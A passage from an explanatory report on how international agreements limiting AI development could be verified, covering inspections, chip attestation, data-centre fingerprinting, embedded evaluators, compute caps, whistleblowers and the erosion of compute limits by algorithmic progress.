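The simplest way to check an agreement is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre is switched off. If it is running, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or only running an existing one (inference).

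Inspectors can check inference by taking a sample of the questions a data centre says it answered, running the same model on them and comparing the results. Tiny rounding differences between chips seemed to rule out an exact match, which left room for hidden work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inspectors with the right information can reproduce an answer exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia chip. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on inference checks alone, because they suit an agreement that stops all training. Checking that training stays within limits is harder, but it would let some training continue, which governments might find easier to accept.

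Chips could also record their own use. Some AI chips can already sign a record of what they ran, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used related features to test a model confidentially with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand a determined state. Researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone, and replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion. Separate devices could instead be attached to record the chips' network traffic or power use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford University's Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues think engineers might design and install such devices within months, whereas new features inside chips would take years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the devices, which still have unsolved technical problems and might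 be needed in the millions.

Any of these checks could expose a company's models or a state's military work. Harack and colleagues propose a way round this:

1. A device at the data centre records a digital fingerprint of the data, a short code that reveals nothing about the data but would change if anyone altered it.
2. The owner later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together.
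3. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprint, then test whether the work was within the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for the first step that would fingerprint all the data entering or leaving a data centre. This would make it harder to get the results of secret work out unnoticed, though it would not stop the work itself. The neutral data centre is further off, and Harack and colleagues list a plan for building one as future research.

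### People inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. They can see which models the researchers are using and how training is going, neither of which is visible by satellite. METR's work at Anthropic showed that this method is available now, although the company could redact what METR published. It suits agreements between companies better than agreements between governments, since Chinese officials have little reason to trust American evaluators invited by an American company.

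Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants each company to report regularly to auditors how much of its computing power goes to serving customers, to safety and to making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would then cap the share that goes to capabilities. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean give the example of a company cutting that share from 64% to 19%, and roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

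They concede that their basic audit could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15% cap might really be using 21%. That would be a serious breach, but still only a third of what the example company used before.

Whistleblower schemes need no new technology, so governments could set them up sooner than most other checks. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reporting and regular meetings between staff and inspectors, so that employers can't easily keep the two groups apart. Frontier models have usually involved many people, with OpenAI crediting 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google crediting 1,254 to Gemini. But the Soviet Union kept a programme of more than 30,000 people largely secret for 15 years. And as AI does more of the research, fewer people will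 be in a position to report anything.

### Limits that wear out

A cap on computing power gets weaker every year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to the three-month run.

| Years from now | H100s needed for the same capability | Power |
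|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 256 MW |
| 1 | 53,000 | 85 MW |
| 2 | 18,000 | 28 MW |
| 3 | 5,900 | 9.5 MW |
| 4 | 2,000 | 3.2 MW |

After three years the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion for falling limits in general. Inspectors could still watch known data centres and track new chips, but they could no longer find hidden sites. Developers can also spread one training run over many smaller sites, which makes each harder to spot. Chip registries and whistleblowers would still help, since neither depends on a site's size.

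MIRI would respond by restricting research that improves algorithms. Parshall, drawing on earlier work, assumes that algorithms would then improve by 50% a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the power needed for the run would take eight years to fall to 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could interview them. They admit that governments could misuse the power to track researchers, but consider racing to superintelligence a greater danger to freedom. A single discovery could also shorten the eight years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power at once.

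Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models from closed developers. If the leading companies alone delayed their releases, people could soon download a model just as capable, and no inspector could recall it. A limit on training would work better, because open-weight developers need large data centres too, but their governments would have to join the agreement.

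Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to police how people run it as well as how developers train new ones, and running a model takes far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues say this would also apply to AI that can do much of the work of AI research, and they designed their treaty, written in November 2025, to stop development before such AI exists. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up research a great deal, the treaty may need the more intrusive controls on running models from the start.

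### How good the checks have to be

In the two-developer game with a 20% risk of disaster, a 44% chance of catching a cheat was enough to sustain an agreement. Inspectors can reach that level more easily when a secret project takes longer. If they have a 3% chance of finding it in any one month, they have a 9% chance over three months and a 52% chance over two years. Checks that rule out large, fast projects are therefore valuable even if small, slow ones remain possible.

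A training run can also be too long to be worth starting, because the developer would do better to start later with better methods. Parshall calculates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the combined yearly growth in hardware, algorithms and spending. Under a treaty like MIRI's, that is about 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03), or two years.

Several weak checks can also add up. Three independent methods that each had a 20% chance of catching a cheat would together have a 49% chance. Real methods are not fully independent, since a state that chose its staff very carefully would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

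All this assumes that cheating takes a long time to produce an advantage. If a modest secret project could use AI to improve itself quickly, inspectors would have much less time. Detection also doesn't help if a country withdraws from the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty leaves existing chips in place, so such a country might be able to resume training before anyone could respond.

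### What is ready, and who is working on it

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent described in November, would be one of the hardest to verify.

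A treaty signed now could still be checked with cruder methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause in training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The newer tools would let the data centres reopen. Shutting them down fits Koopmanschap and Barten's view that cutting the power is the reliable fallback, but it would make a treaty very expensive, because the same data centres run the AI that hospitals and businesses already use.

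Most of the work on verification comes from universities, research institutes and small firms. Amodo Design, one of these firms, provides AI chips fitted with measuring instruments for research. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which studies whether a chip's electric current can confirm what its owner reports, acknowledges a member of Amodo's staff. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, a TIME article, Perrigo (2026) describes those building the technology as a small group of engineers. In July the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said the world still lacked the tools to slow AI deliberately.

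Companies can try these tools before there is a treaty, and Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilot schemes. A developer that already gives evaluators access could let them fit sensors to part of one data centre, then pay outside experts to try to defeat the sensors.
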